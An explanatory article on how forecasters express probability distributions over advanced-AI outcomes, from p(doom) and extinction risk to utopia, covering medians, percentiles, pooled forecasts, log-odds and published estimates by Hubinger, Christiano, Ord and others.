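# Probability distributions over the outcomes of advanced AI, and why people find very wide ones hard to reason about

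## What a probability distribution over AI futures is

A probability distribution is a list or curve that divides 100% of probability among all the outcomes someone considers possible. Many people who forecast the effects of advanced artificial intelligence give real weight both to human extinction and to a world without poverty or most diseases, with many less extreme possibilities in between. A distribution like this, with substantial probability on outcomes very far apart, is called wide. Researchers have shared such forecasts for years, but usually they share only one number from them. That number is informally called p(doom), which is a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

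In September 2026 that number reached the general public. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at two leading developers, OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both of irresponsibility, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), wrote in support that he and his colleagues sincerely think AI might wipe out humanity. He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," as quoted by Axios in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

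Coxon's post drew over 110 million views. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw Hubinger's reply, which came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reported another cynical interpretation, that big companies talk up the danger to attract rules that would keep out new competitors.

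Retellings of Hubinger's claim soon left parts of it out. He gave the figure as his own view, not Anthropic's, and he rates the risk from today's models as low, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out. His estimate covered the decade from September 2026, which ends in 2036, but The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) and Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) both gave it as a chance of more than 10% by 2030. If the risk is spread evenly over those ten years, less than half of it falls before 2031, so the retellings more than doubled the risk he claimed by 2030.

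Even with its deadline, Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers only one of many possible outcomes. The others share the remaining probability, which is less than 90%. They include extinction in 2040, a world where people survive but no longer run things, one where AI progress stalls and 2036 looks a lot like 2026, and one where AI cures most cancers. Hubinger's post gave no breakdown of the remaining probability.

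Other people have divided the probability among outcomes in quite different ways. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put a 25% chance on things going "really, really badly" and 75% on "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Those figures leave nothing for outcomes in between, though he was speaking on a conference stage and might not defend that. A commenter on Richard Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* took nearly the opposite view, putting much of the non-extinction probability on AI never becoming superhuman, so that the likelier outcomes are "we die or not much changes". Amodei and the commenter could give the same p(doom) and still disagree about the other outcomes.

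### Reading a distribution

A credence is a person's own degree of belief, stated as a probability. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely has a credence of 70% in rain. Critics dislike p(doom) because nobody has measured anything to get it; Shendruk calls it "a hunch with a percent sign". That is a fair description of a credence, and some people who hold one agree. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk at 10% to 20%, and says that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

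A distribution is a full set of credences that adds up to 100%. Take someone about to have a kitchen rebuilt, who thinks there is a 40% chance that the work takes two months, 30% that it takes three, 20% that it takes six, and 10% that it drags on for twenty. The mode, the single most likely value, is two months. The median is the halfway point: count up from the short end until half the probability is behind you, and you arrive at three months. The mean is the probability-weighted average, so each length counts in proportion to its chance:

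(0.4 × 2) + (0.3 × 3) + (0.2 × 6) + (0.1 × 20) = 4.9 months.

All three are reasonable answers to how long it will take. The twenty-month case is the tail, the part of a distribution far from its middle. It has a tenth of the probability and contributes two months to the mean of 4.9.

People often confuse the mode with the median in arguments about AI. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and in one of its endings an AI exterminates humanity in 2030. In his skeptical essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) points out that 2027 was the forecasters' modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Readers who think the title gives the year by which the forecasters expected the scenario to have more likely than not come true are mistaking the mode for the median.

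Means cause a different confusion, because the mean can be a value that no possible future contains. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) observes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That number is a mean. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the effort changes nothing, and in the remaining one it saves all eight billion people.

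A percentile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies. A child at the 90th percentile for height is taller than 90% of children the same age. The range from the 10th percentile to the 90th is called the 80% interval. If a commuter's 80% interval for a trip is 25 to 50 minutes, they think there is a 10% chance it will take less than 25 minutes and a 10% chance it will take more than 50.

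Hanania cites a December 2024 survey in which the researchers at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of concern put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1%, 10% and 25%. Those percentiles rank people, so the gap between 1% and 25% is disagreement among the researchers and need not reflect uncertainty in any one of them. Averaging everyone's distributions produces a pooled distribution that mixes disagreement with individual uncertainty, so it can be very wide even when each person is quite sure.

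Finally, a distribution is two-peaked (or bimodal) when it has two separate clusters of likely outcomes with little probability between them. For example, if a traveler is equally likely to catch the noon train or have to wait for the one at six, her mean arrival time is in the middle of the afternoon, even though she will not arrive then.

### When, how large, how good

A person "forecasting AI" may be forecasting any of three quantities, and plenty of arguments come from failing to notice which.

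One kind of distribution covers when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed AI researchers in late 2023 about a closely related milestone, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer was a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. This distribution doesn't cover whether the machines would be good for people.

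People also forecast the size of AI's effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a panel whose median expert expected AI by 2040 to be comparable to a "technology of the century". The size of the effects doesn't determine whether they are good or bad, since the end of disease and human extinction would both be very large effects.

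The remaining question is how good or bad the effects are for humanity, and Grace and colleagues asked it separately. They told respondents to suppose that the machines exist and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact.

A p(doom) with a deadline combines the probability that transformative AI arrives by that date with the probability that, if it does, it causes extinction by then. Suppose two invented forecasters, Ann and Ben, each make a ten-year forecast. Ann gives transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving and, if it does, a 12.5% chance of causing extinction in that time. Ben gives it a 12.5% chance of arriving and, if it does, an 80% chance of causing extinction. Multiplying their two probabilities gives each of them a p(doom) of 10%. If a company built transformative AI next month, Ann's p(doom) would rise to 12.5% and Ben's to 80%.

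### An invented forecast, and what p(doom) leaves out

An invented forecast of the long-run impact of advanced AI on humanity, assuming someone builds it, might be 10% extremely bad, 10% bad, 15% neutral, 30% good and 35% extremely good. The five categories follow those in the researchers' survey, whose wording *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reproduces. The survey gives human extinction as an example of "extremely bad" and rapid growth in human flourishing as an example of "extremely good". In this forecast, "extremely bad" means an existential catastrophe, and the 10% for it has no deadline, unlike Hubinger's.

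The mode of this forecast is "extremely good" and the median is "good". The forecast is wide but has a single peak, since the probability never falls between the bad end and the good end. The 80% interval runs from the lower edge of "bad" into "extremely good", so it leaves out extinction. Publishing only p(doom) would include extinction but wouldn't show how the rest of the probability is spread. The forecast has no mean until someone decides how many "good" outcomes it takes to balance an "extremely bad" one, and people disagree about that a great deal.

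Two more invented forecasts, set beside it, share its first number:

| Long-run impact | The invented forecast | Ordinary change | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Bad | 10% | 15% | 2% |
| Neutral | 15% | 60% | 3% |
| Good | 30% | 14% | 5% |
| Extremely good | 35% | 1% | 80% |

All three forecasters have a p(doom) of 10%, but the chance of an outcome on the good side is 65% in the invented forecast, 15% under "ordinary change" and 85% under "all or nothing". If AI development stopped tomorrow, the "ordinary change" forecaster would give up very little, while the "all or nothing" forecaster would give up an 80% chance of something wonderful.

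The single number that p(doom) keeps from a distribution is ambiguous, because speakers mean different things by doom. The meanings Axios lists are literal extinction, the collapse of civilization and humanity's loss of control over society. Shendruk defines the term as human extinction, then gives a table of famous people's values that puts Amodei at 10% to 25%. But the 25% Amodei gave on stage was for things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. The figures in such a table may be answers to different questions, even though they look like a range of opinion on one.

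Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, uses a story about a mainframe manufacturer to show that an accurate number can be of little use. The company's planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power, and their total might have been exactly right. But they had not thought seriously about whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and game consoles, which was what the company needed to know. Harford suspects that swapping p(doom) estimates is often a way of avoiding serious conversations about AI.

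He also describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems estimate the chance that AI causes harms of several sizes, from a thousand deaths to the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of deaths on the scale of a billion at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, far below Hubinger's estimate. Covering several sizes and dates makes the forecast much richer than a single percentage, and people can check the predictions about smaller harms. But it covers only bad outcomes, so a forecaster could agree with every figure and still expect either stagnation or paradise in the remaining cases.

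### Four views of the right shape

People who consider the whole range of outcomes disagree about how to spread probability across it. Some would give probability to all of it, as the invented forecast does, because they think nobody knows enough to rule much out; most of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed gave at least some probability to both extremes. Others expect AI to go either extremely well or extremely badly, with little chance of anything in between. Amodei's 25% and 75% are a crude version of this view.

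A narrow forecast puts nearly all the probability on one kind of outcome. Two groups with little else in common make such forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to start the worry about AI, puts p(doom) above 95%. Others expect AI to change the world about as much as earlier technologies did, and at a similar pace. A third view is that nobody should state these forecasts as numbers, at least not to governments. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that the figures are guesses that people mistake for measurements.

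Much of the disagreement is about how well anyone can predict a development without precedent. People who spread their probability widely and people who refuse to give probabilities both think we can't predict it well, but they draw opposite conclusions from that. Supporters of the spread-out and two-peaked distributions disagree about whether a middling world can last. Humanity might live alongside transformative AI for centuries and end up only somewhat better or worse off, or such a world might sooner or later tip toward one of the extremes. People who make narrow forecasts think the existing evidence is strong enough to settle what the outcome will be, but they disagree about which evidence and which outcome. Those who reject numbers also disagree with those who give them about whether a probability with no track record behind it tells a decision-maker anything more than "we don't know"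 would.

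## How to write down a forecast that includes both disaster and great benefit

Publishing a whole forecast, and not only p(doom), requires choosing a format. AI forecasters mostly use labeled categories, percentiles of something measurable, scenarios, or a score for how good the future is. All four leave something out, and a forecast that looks spread out in one format can look two-peaked in another.

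### Labeled categories

The five categories of the invented forecast have room for every outcome, including extinction, and the forecaster doesn't need to measure anything.

The categories have an order but no set distances between them, so a reader can't tell whether the forecaster thinks going from "neutral" to "good" matters as much as going from "good" to "extremely good". People also sort the same future into different categories. The computer scientists Aaronson and Barak point out in *Five Worlds of AI* that some people might call a future a success while others call it a dystopia, just as people now disagree about whether modern economies are mainly a story of escape from poverty or of inequality. When the physicist John Preskill asked them where they would put a world in which everyone becomes a cyborg, Aaronson said it depends on whether you think being a cyborg is heaven, hell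 or neither. So two forecasters could expect the same events and still publish different distributions.

### Percentiles of something measurable

Economists prefer quantities that they can check later, such as GDP per person. A forecaster could publish the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of American income per person in 2050, and people could compare them with the actual figure that year. But the forecaster would also have to decide how to count futures in which no one is alive.

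In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart that illustrates the difficulty of putting disaster and great benefit in one forecast. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, by Wynne and Derr, plots US GDP per person since 1870, which has grown by about 1.9% a year through two world wars and the Great Depression, and then draws four lines out to 2050. One line continues the old trend. Another adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, the low end of a range from Goldman Sachs economists that goes up to 3.0 points.

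The remaining two lines show a "singularity", in which AI surpasses human intelligence and changes the world very fast. In the benign version, machines learn to produce everything and the line rises almost straight up. In the other, the machines turn on humanity and the line, labeled "extinction", drops to zero, according to Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*.

Wynne and Derr see little evidence for putting much weight on either extreme, and they don't give probabilities for any of the lines, so the chart is not a probability distribution. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, correctly objects that the two singularity lines come from no model, regression or spreadsheet, though Wynne and Derr do call them hypothetical. Without those lines, the chart would make the future look rather predictable. If extra productivity growth raises income growth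 by the same amount, an additional 0.3 points a year for ten years would leave Americans about 3% richer in 2050 than on the old trend, and Goldman's 3.0 points would leave them about a third richer.

Thornhill jokes in *Who's right about AI* that in an extinction "GDP goes to zero". But the chart shows GDP per person, and with no people left that is zero divided by zero. A forecaster can count extinction as zero income, but percentiles may still not show it. Someone who thinks extinction has a 9% chance could publish their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and all three could be well above zero.

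GDP can also be high in a terrible future, such as one where a dictator controls a workforce of robots or AI systems have pushed humans aside. The best way to use this format is probably to give the chance of extinction separately and then the percentiles for the futures where people survive, though those percentiles would still cover only GDP.

### Scenarios and steps

Aaronson and Barak describe five scenarios, which they call worlds. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls and AI ends up a bit like nuclear power, useful but far short of what people expected. In Futurama, AI is as important as the industrial revolution, humans keep using it as a tool, and the results are mostly good. AI-Dystopia has similar technology, but it brings mass surveillance and job losses and enriches a tiny elite. In Singularia, AIs improve themselves until they are like benevolent gods and give people everything they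 need. In Paperclipalypse, AIs of similar power wipe out humanity, possibly as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

Scenarios are much easier to picture than percentiles, and a set of them can include both extinction and paradise. They also show that people can be worried about different things. One reader of the essay noticed that some people in AI safety argue about Futurama versus AI-Dystopia while others argue about Singularia versus Paperclipalypse, and that both groups seem to assume AI won't fizzle.

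Aaronson and Barak assign no probabilities to their five AI worlds, and it would be hard to add them. They took the idea from the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds that correspond to different answers to open mathematical questions. Only one of Impagliazzo's worlds can be the real one, and which one it is never changes. The AI worlds can mix, humanity could move from one to another, and the essay focuses on extreme cases rather than covering every possibility. A forecaster dividing 100% among them would have to pick a date and add a sixth world for "anything else".

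Researchers sometimes put probabilities on scenarios. In a survey reported in InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026), the average economist gave a 61% chance to "moderate or rapid" AI progress by 2030. That forecast covers only what AI will be able to do.

*Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* presents a more detailed set of estimates, which Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published in 2023. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, made up of 15% for AI that humans build and 7% for smarter AI that those systems go on to build. He gave a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes such as war or terrorism. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same ten years.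 That 46% consists of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for other permanent failures, such as a lasting dystopia or people driving themselves crazy.

His three headline figures overlap, so adding them up would be a mistake. Regrouping them into outcomes that don't overlap gives a proper distribution:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most people die | 11% |
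| AI takeover, and most people survive | 11% |
| No takeover, but most people die | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% |
| Everything else | 54% |

The regrouping is slightly rough because it puts all of the takeover risk within the ten years, whereas Christiano has said that almost all of it falls there. He has also said his numbers change from day to day, so he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

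Christiano's p(doom) could be 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on what a journalist means by doom. Subtracting 46% from 100% leaves 54%, which would be just as easy to mistake for his probability of a good future. In a comment on the graphs, a reader imagines an immortal dictator who rules the world with AI for a thousand years, after which things might turn out wonderfully. This future is neither good nor irreversibly ruined, so the 54% would have to include it, along with any futures in which AI makes little difference.

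Other forecasters break a single disaster into steps and multiply their probabilities. They estimate the chance that someone builds very powerful AI, then the chance that such an AI would be misaligned, then the chance that nobody could stop a misaligned one, and so on. This makes it easy to see which step two people disagree about. But like p(doom), this method lumps all the beneficial outcomes together in the remaining probability.

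### A share of the best achievable future

The last format is a scale from 0, for a future worth nothing, to 100, for the best future humanity could achieve. The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi use a scale of this kind. Suppose the five categories of the invented forecast get the values 0, 20, 40, 70 and 100. The forecast now has a mean:

(0.10 × 0) + (0.10 × 20) + (0.15 × 40) + (0.30 × 70) + (0.35 × 100) = 64.

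The median, "good", becomes 70, and the mode, "extremely good", becomes 100. The standard deviation measures how far outcomes typically are from the mean of 64. To calculate it, we square each value's distance from the mean, average the squares weighted by their probabilities, and take the square root. The average of the squares, called the variance, is 1,154, so the standard deviation is about 34.

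A reader who saw only these four numbers would have no way to discover the 10% at zero. To see this, compare the invented forecast with one in which catastrophe is impossible:

| Value | Invented forecast | Forecast without catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 20 | 10% | 29% |
| 40 | 15% | 12% |
| 70 | 30% | 19% |
| 100 | 35% | 40% |

The second forecast also has a mean of 64, a median of 70, a mode of 100 and a standard deviation of 34, to the nearest whole number, so anyone who cares about the difference between a poor future and no future needs the probability at zero stated separately.

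The values assigned to the categories are a matter of opinion. Someone who thinks the best achievable future is vastly better than anything people would ordinarily call good might score the categories 0, 1, 2, 5 and 100. With the same probabilities, the mean falls from 64 to about 37, and the forecast becomes two-peaked, with 65% of the probability between 0 and 5 and 35% at 100. The scale also can't represent futures worse than extinction unless it includes negative values.

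### How the scale changes the shape

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, while 90% is about +2.2 and 10% is about −2.2. Many forecasters like this scale because it shows the drop from 1% to 0.1% as a large change, which it is, though the two look nearly identical on an ordinary chart.

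Suppose a pollster asks thousands of people for their p(doom) and finds that the answers, in log-odds, form a bell curve centered on 0, which is 50%. When the pollster redraws the chart with ordinary percentages, the answers near the ends bunch up. Going from log-odds of 0 to 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73%, but going from 4 to 5 raises it only from 98.2% to 99.3%, so everyone between 4 and 5 has to fit into about one percentage point.

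If the bell curve of log-odds is narrow, few people are far from the middle and the chart of probabilities keeps its single peak. If the curve is wide enough, so many people bunch up near 0% and 100% that the chart has a peak near each end and a dip at 50%. Vila, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved in *Unit-log-symmetric models* (2022) that the single peak splits in two when the variance of the log-odds exceeds 2, a standard deviation of about 1.4.

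The reason for the 2 is fairly simple. If p is the probability and x is its log-odds, then the height of the curve on the percentage chart is its height on the log-odds chart divided by p(1 − p). Setting the slope of the new curve to zero gives

x / variance = 2p − 1.

Both sides of the equation are zero at even odds, so the distribution always has a peak or a dip there. Near even odds, the right side grows half as fast as x. If the variance is 2 or less, the left side grows at least that fast, so the two sides are equal only at even odds, where the distribution has its one peak. If the variance is more than 2, they are also equal at one point above even odds and one below, and the distribution peaks at those two points with a dip between them. With a variance of 4, for example, the peaks are at about 2% and 98% and are nearly twice as high as the dip.

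So the pollster could use the same answers to announce that the public has split into two camps or that opinion clusters around 50%. The amount of probability in a given range doesn't depend on the chart. With a variance of 4, about 73% of the answers are between 10% and 90% however the pollster draws them. So it's safer to ask how much probability is in the middle than how many peaks there are.

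Professionals make this mistake too. *A comment on priors for Bayesian occupancy models* (Northrup and Gerber, 2018) looks at how ecologists estimate the chance that a species lives at a given site. Ecologists often start with a very wide bell curve in log-odds because they want to assume as little as possible before they see the data. Converted to percentages, that curve is a strong assumption that the species is either almost certainly there or almost certainly absent.

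This can affect the results. When Northrup and Gerber analyzed bird counts from over 1,000 sites in Oregon, most versions of the analysis showed that habitat affected where gray jays lived, but the version with the widest starting curve did not. The same arithmetic applies to an AI forecast when the forecaster draws a very wide curve in log-odds to express that they don't know.

### Wide boxes and equal chances

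The choice of categories can also create peaks. Suppose an economist's forecast for growth next year is a bell curve with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 3 points, and she has to divide it among six boxes on a form: below 0%, 0 to 1%, 1 to 2%, 2 to 3%, 3 to 4%, and above 4%. She enters 25%, 12%, 13%, 13%, 12% and 25%. This looks as though she expects either a slump or a boom, but the single most likely value in her forecast is 2%, and the end boxes are large only because they have no outer limit.

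The same goes for "extremely good" in the invented forecast. It covers everything from an end to poverty to benefits nobody has thought of yet, so some of its 35% comes from how much it includes. The problem is worse because people's answers also shift with the categories a form offers.

If someone who feels they know nothing gives every outcome an equal chance, their forecast still depends on how they divide up the outcomes. One person might give each of Aaronson and Barak's five worlds 20%, including Paperclipalypse, in which AI wipes out humanity. Another might ask whether AI fizzles and, if it doesn't, whether it becomes godlike and whether things go well, with 50% on each answer. That gives AI-Fizzle 50% and each of the other four worlds 12.5%. A third might ask only whether AI wipes out humanity, which puts extinction at 50%. All three could say that they have no idea what will happen,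 but their probabilities of extinction range from 12.5% to 50%.

In *What are the odds?*, the philosopher Grossi (2025) considers a model in which disaster has to get past several layers of protection. He argues that for someone with no reason to favor one possibility over another, the probability of disaster is higher than it first seems, because of how the layers relate to one another. A forecast that treats possibilities as equally likely therefore needs to list them.

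### Pooling several people's forecasts

If one forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance and another gives it 90%, the pooled forecast, the average of the two, is 50%. Two forecasters who both say 50% produce the same pooled forecast, but the first pair disagree sharply and are each fairly sure, while the second pair agree that they don't know.

Variance can separate each forecaster's own uncertainty from disagreement between forecasters. If extinction counts as 1 and survival as 0, a forecaster who gives extinction a probability of p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. The variance of a pooled forecast is the average of the forecasters' own variances, which measures their uncertainty, plus the variance of their individual means, which measures their disagreement.

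| Forecasters | Pooled forecast | Within-person variance | Between-person variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

For the first pair, each person's own variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Each forecast is 0.4 away from the pooled 0.5, which adds 0.4² = 0.16, so disagreement makes up 64% of the pooled variance of 0.25. One of these two people is probably badly wrong, and comparing their reasons might show which. To become less uncertain, the second pair would need to learn something that neither of them knows.

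The same split works for a whole distribution. If the outcomes are scored 0, 20, 40, 70 and 100, the "ordinary change" and "all or nothing" forecasters from the earlier table have means of about 38 and 85. Their pooled forecast gives 31.5% to "neutral", 9.5% to "good" and 40.5% to "extremely good". It dips at "good" because one person expects little change and the other expects an extremely good outcome. Its standard deviation is about 36, close to the 34 of the invented forecast, which came from a single uncertain person. About 44% of the pooled variance comes from disagreement between the two forecasters, which a reader couldn't tell from the pooled forecast alone.

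### A distribution over the risk itself

Some forecasters give a distribution for p(doom), which is itself a probability. They reason that the risk depends on facts nobody knows yet, such as how hard it is to align a powerful AI, and that it is high if those facts are unfavorable and low if they aren't. The best-known example is Bates's essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, also published under the pen name Froolow.

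Bates started from six steps, proposed by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, that all have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. He asked readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk to estimate the probability of each step, and got 42 responses. Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%. He then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the six, and repeat this 5,000 times. He borrowed this method from three researchers who had used it to argue that we shouldn't be surprised to find no sign of alien civilizations.

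The risk was below 3% in about half of the 5,000 simulated worlds and 50% or more in around 5% of them. Low results are so common because the probabilities of the six steps are multiplied together, and one low probability can reduce the total more than one high probability can raise it. If each step has a 60% chance, the total is about 4.7%. If one step drops to 10%, the total falls to about 0.8%, and raising another to 100% only brings it back to 1.3%.

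Bates summarized the 5,000 results with the geometric mean of the odds, which is found by multiplying the odds together and taking a root, and got 1.6%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with two estimates, 1% and 10%. Their odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, and the geometric mean is about 1 to 30, or 3.2%. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, of the two probabilities is 5.5%. For Bates's results the arithmetic mean was about 9.7%, six times his headline figure.

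Critics replied that anyone who has to make a single decision should use the arithmetic mean. Suppose one ferry sinks on 1% of its trips and another sinks on 19%, and a coin toss decides which one you board. If 1,000 people do this, about 500 will board each ferry and about 5 + 95 = 100 of them will sink, so your risk is 10%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 4.6%, and an insurer who based premiums on that figure would lose money. In the same way, if half the possible worlds have a 1% risk of catastrophe and half have 19%, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and that is the figure to use when deciding how much to spend on preventing it.

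The critics are right about this. Bates's simulated worlds are alternatives, and only one of them is real. The geometric mean has beaten the simple average on large sets of past forecasts, but there it was combining the views of several people about the same event, each of whom had some of the evidence.

His random mixing also lowers the average by ignoring the correlation between each person's answers. Suppose an optimist gives 10% to each of three steps and a pessimist gives 90% to each. Their own totals are 0.1% and 72.9%, which average 36.5%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the average to 12.5%, because most of the mixtures include at least one of the optimist's low numbers. Real people who give one step a low probability also tend to give the others low probabilities, though less consistently. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers instead, the geometric mean rose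 from 1.6% to 2.3% and the arithmetic mean from 9.7% to 17.3%.

Bates is still right that an average hides the spread. If you could find out which ferry was at the dock, you would board one and refuse the other, and the 10% average would be no use to you. Bates thinks funders should put much more money into working out whether we live in a high-risk world or a low-risk one, because the two need such different precautions.

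## The case for spreading probability across the whole range

The best-developed argument for a wide forecast is about when transformative AI will arrive. In Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord says he thinks there isn't enough evidence for anyone to pin down the date, so people should give real probability to a wide range of years instead of choosing between short and long timelines.

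Most public argument about when advanced AI will arrive is between two camps. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median estimate of 2045 for AI that can do all remote work. Ord observes that both camps contain smart, well-informed people from different fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person can judge. To be confident in one camp's dates, you have to believe that the other camp is very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly. But if the two camps are equally capable, each will see more clearly half the time, so neither they nor onlookers should be confident in either set of dates.

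Ord also argues that even the best-known forecasters aren't sure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is known for very short timelines, and he publishes a full distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Such AI can't arrive earlier than today but could arrive very late, so the curve rises quickly to its peak and then declines over decades. Kokotajlo puts 28% on the current American presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on all later ones.

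Ord's own distribution has a similar shape but is even wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, gives somewhat earlier dates in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026).

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval: 2027 to after 2050 |
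| Alexander | AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | Middle 50%: 2027 to 2045 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 80% interval: 2029 to about 2126 |

The three are forecasting different things, so part of the gap between their medians is a difference in definition.

Ord's two arguments correspond to the two parts of a pooled forecast's variance, the disagreement between forecasters and each one's own uncertainty. He suggests that a reasonable approach is to average the distributions that Kokotajlo, Erdil and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave in 2023, which have very different medians but overlap a good deal. Averaging can count the same doubt twice, though. Alexander keeps a quarter of his probability for dates after 2045, partly to leave room for smart people who expect AI to be a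 normal technology. Their disagreement is a good reason for him to widen his forecast, but averaging it with theirs adds the disagreement again and makes the result somewhat too wide.

### From when to how good

Ord's argument also applies to whether AI will be good for people, if informed people disagree about that and are unsure of their own answers. Both seem to be true. Brianna Rosen, who runs a technology policy program at Oxford, says top AI experts will give you "5 different answers" about whether or when anyone can solve alignment, according to Cybernews' *AI revolution fears grow as Oxford expert challenges hype*.

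Even people who are very worried about advanced AI disagree with each other. In August 2026 Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had worked at several AI labs and at the UK's AI Security Institute. gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) records that they began by stating beliefs the other might reject, with the listener holding a hand higher the more he disagreed. When Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligent AI is roughly beyond the reach of current human institutions, Irving held his hand high. Two months later Irving put the chance that such AI kills everyone at about 50%.

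Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a graph called "How Hard Is AI Safety?" that compares three probability distributions over how difficult it is to make AI safe. Olah and Anthropic spread their probability along the scale from easy to nearly impossible. Hubinger (2025) reproduced the graph in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he first wrote for colleagues at Anthropic.

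A spread over difficulty leads to a spread over outcomes. Suppose an invented forecaster divides the difficulty into four levels and estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe at each:

| How hard safety is | Probability | Chance of catastrophe if so | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 1% | 0.3 points |
| Moderate | 40% | 10% | 4 points |
| Very hard | 20% | 50% | 10 points |
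| Nearly impossible | 10% | 90% | 9 points |

The contributions add up to a p(doom) of about 23%. The two hardest levels have only 30% of the probability but contribute 19 of the 23 percentage points. So this forecaster can expect safety to be easy or moderate and still think there is nearly a one in four chance of catastrophe.

Readers can also use the table to compare kinds of safety work. A technique that removed all the risk at the moderate level would cut p(doom) by 4 points. One that made the very hard level only as dangerous as the moderate level would cut it by 8, though such a technique might be much harder to find.

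### Forecasters who keep both extremes open

Alexander comes closest to publishing a full distribution of this kind. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance (24% overall) that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values or a nuclear war along the way. He gives a 40% chance that the world of 2100 looks like utopia to its inhabitants, and a 20% chance that it also looks like utopia to us.

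Those figures add up to 84%, which leaves at least 16% for futures that are neither ruined nor utopian. It could be more, because a few worlds might belong in two categories. For example, a dictator who keeps everyone happy forever might curtail human potential while his subjects think they live in paradise. Alexander also puts a lot of probability in the middle. Half of his 40% is for worlds that their inhabitants would like but we would not, including ones where very effective entertainment makes people happy but they lose important parts of human life.

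Others who made such statements in 2026 gave much less detail. In TIME's *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Irving says he isn't claiming precision with his 50% and uses it to show that several of the most basic debates about AI remain unresolved. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, put the chance of extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilization at about one in three, according to NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026). He called the figure intuitive and also said that trustworthy AI is a solvable scientific problem.

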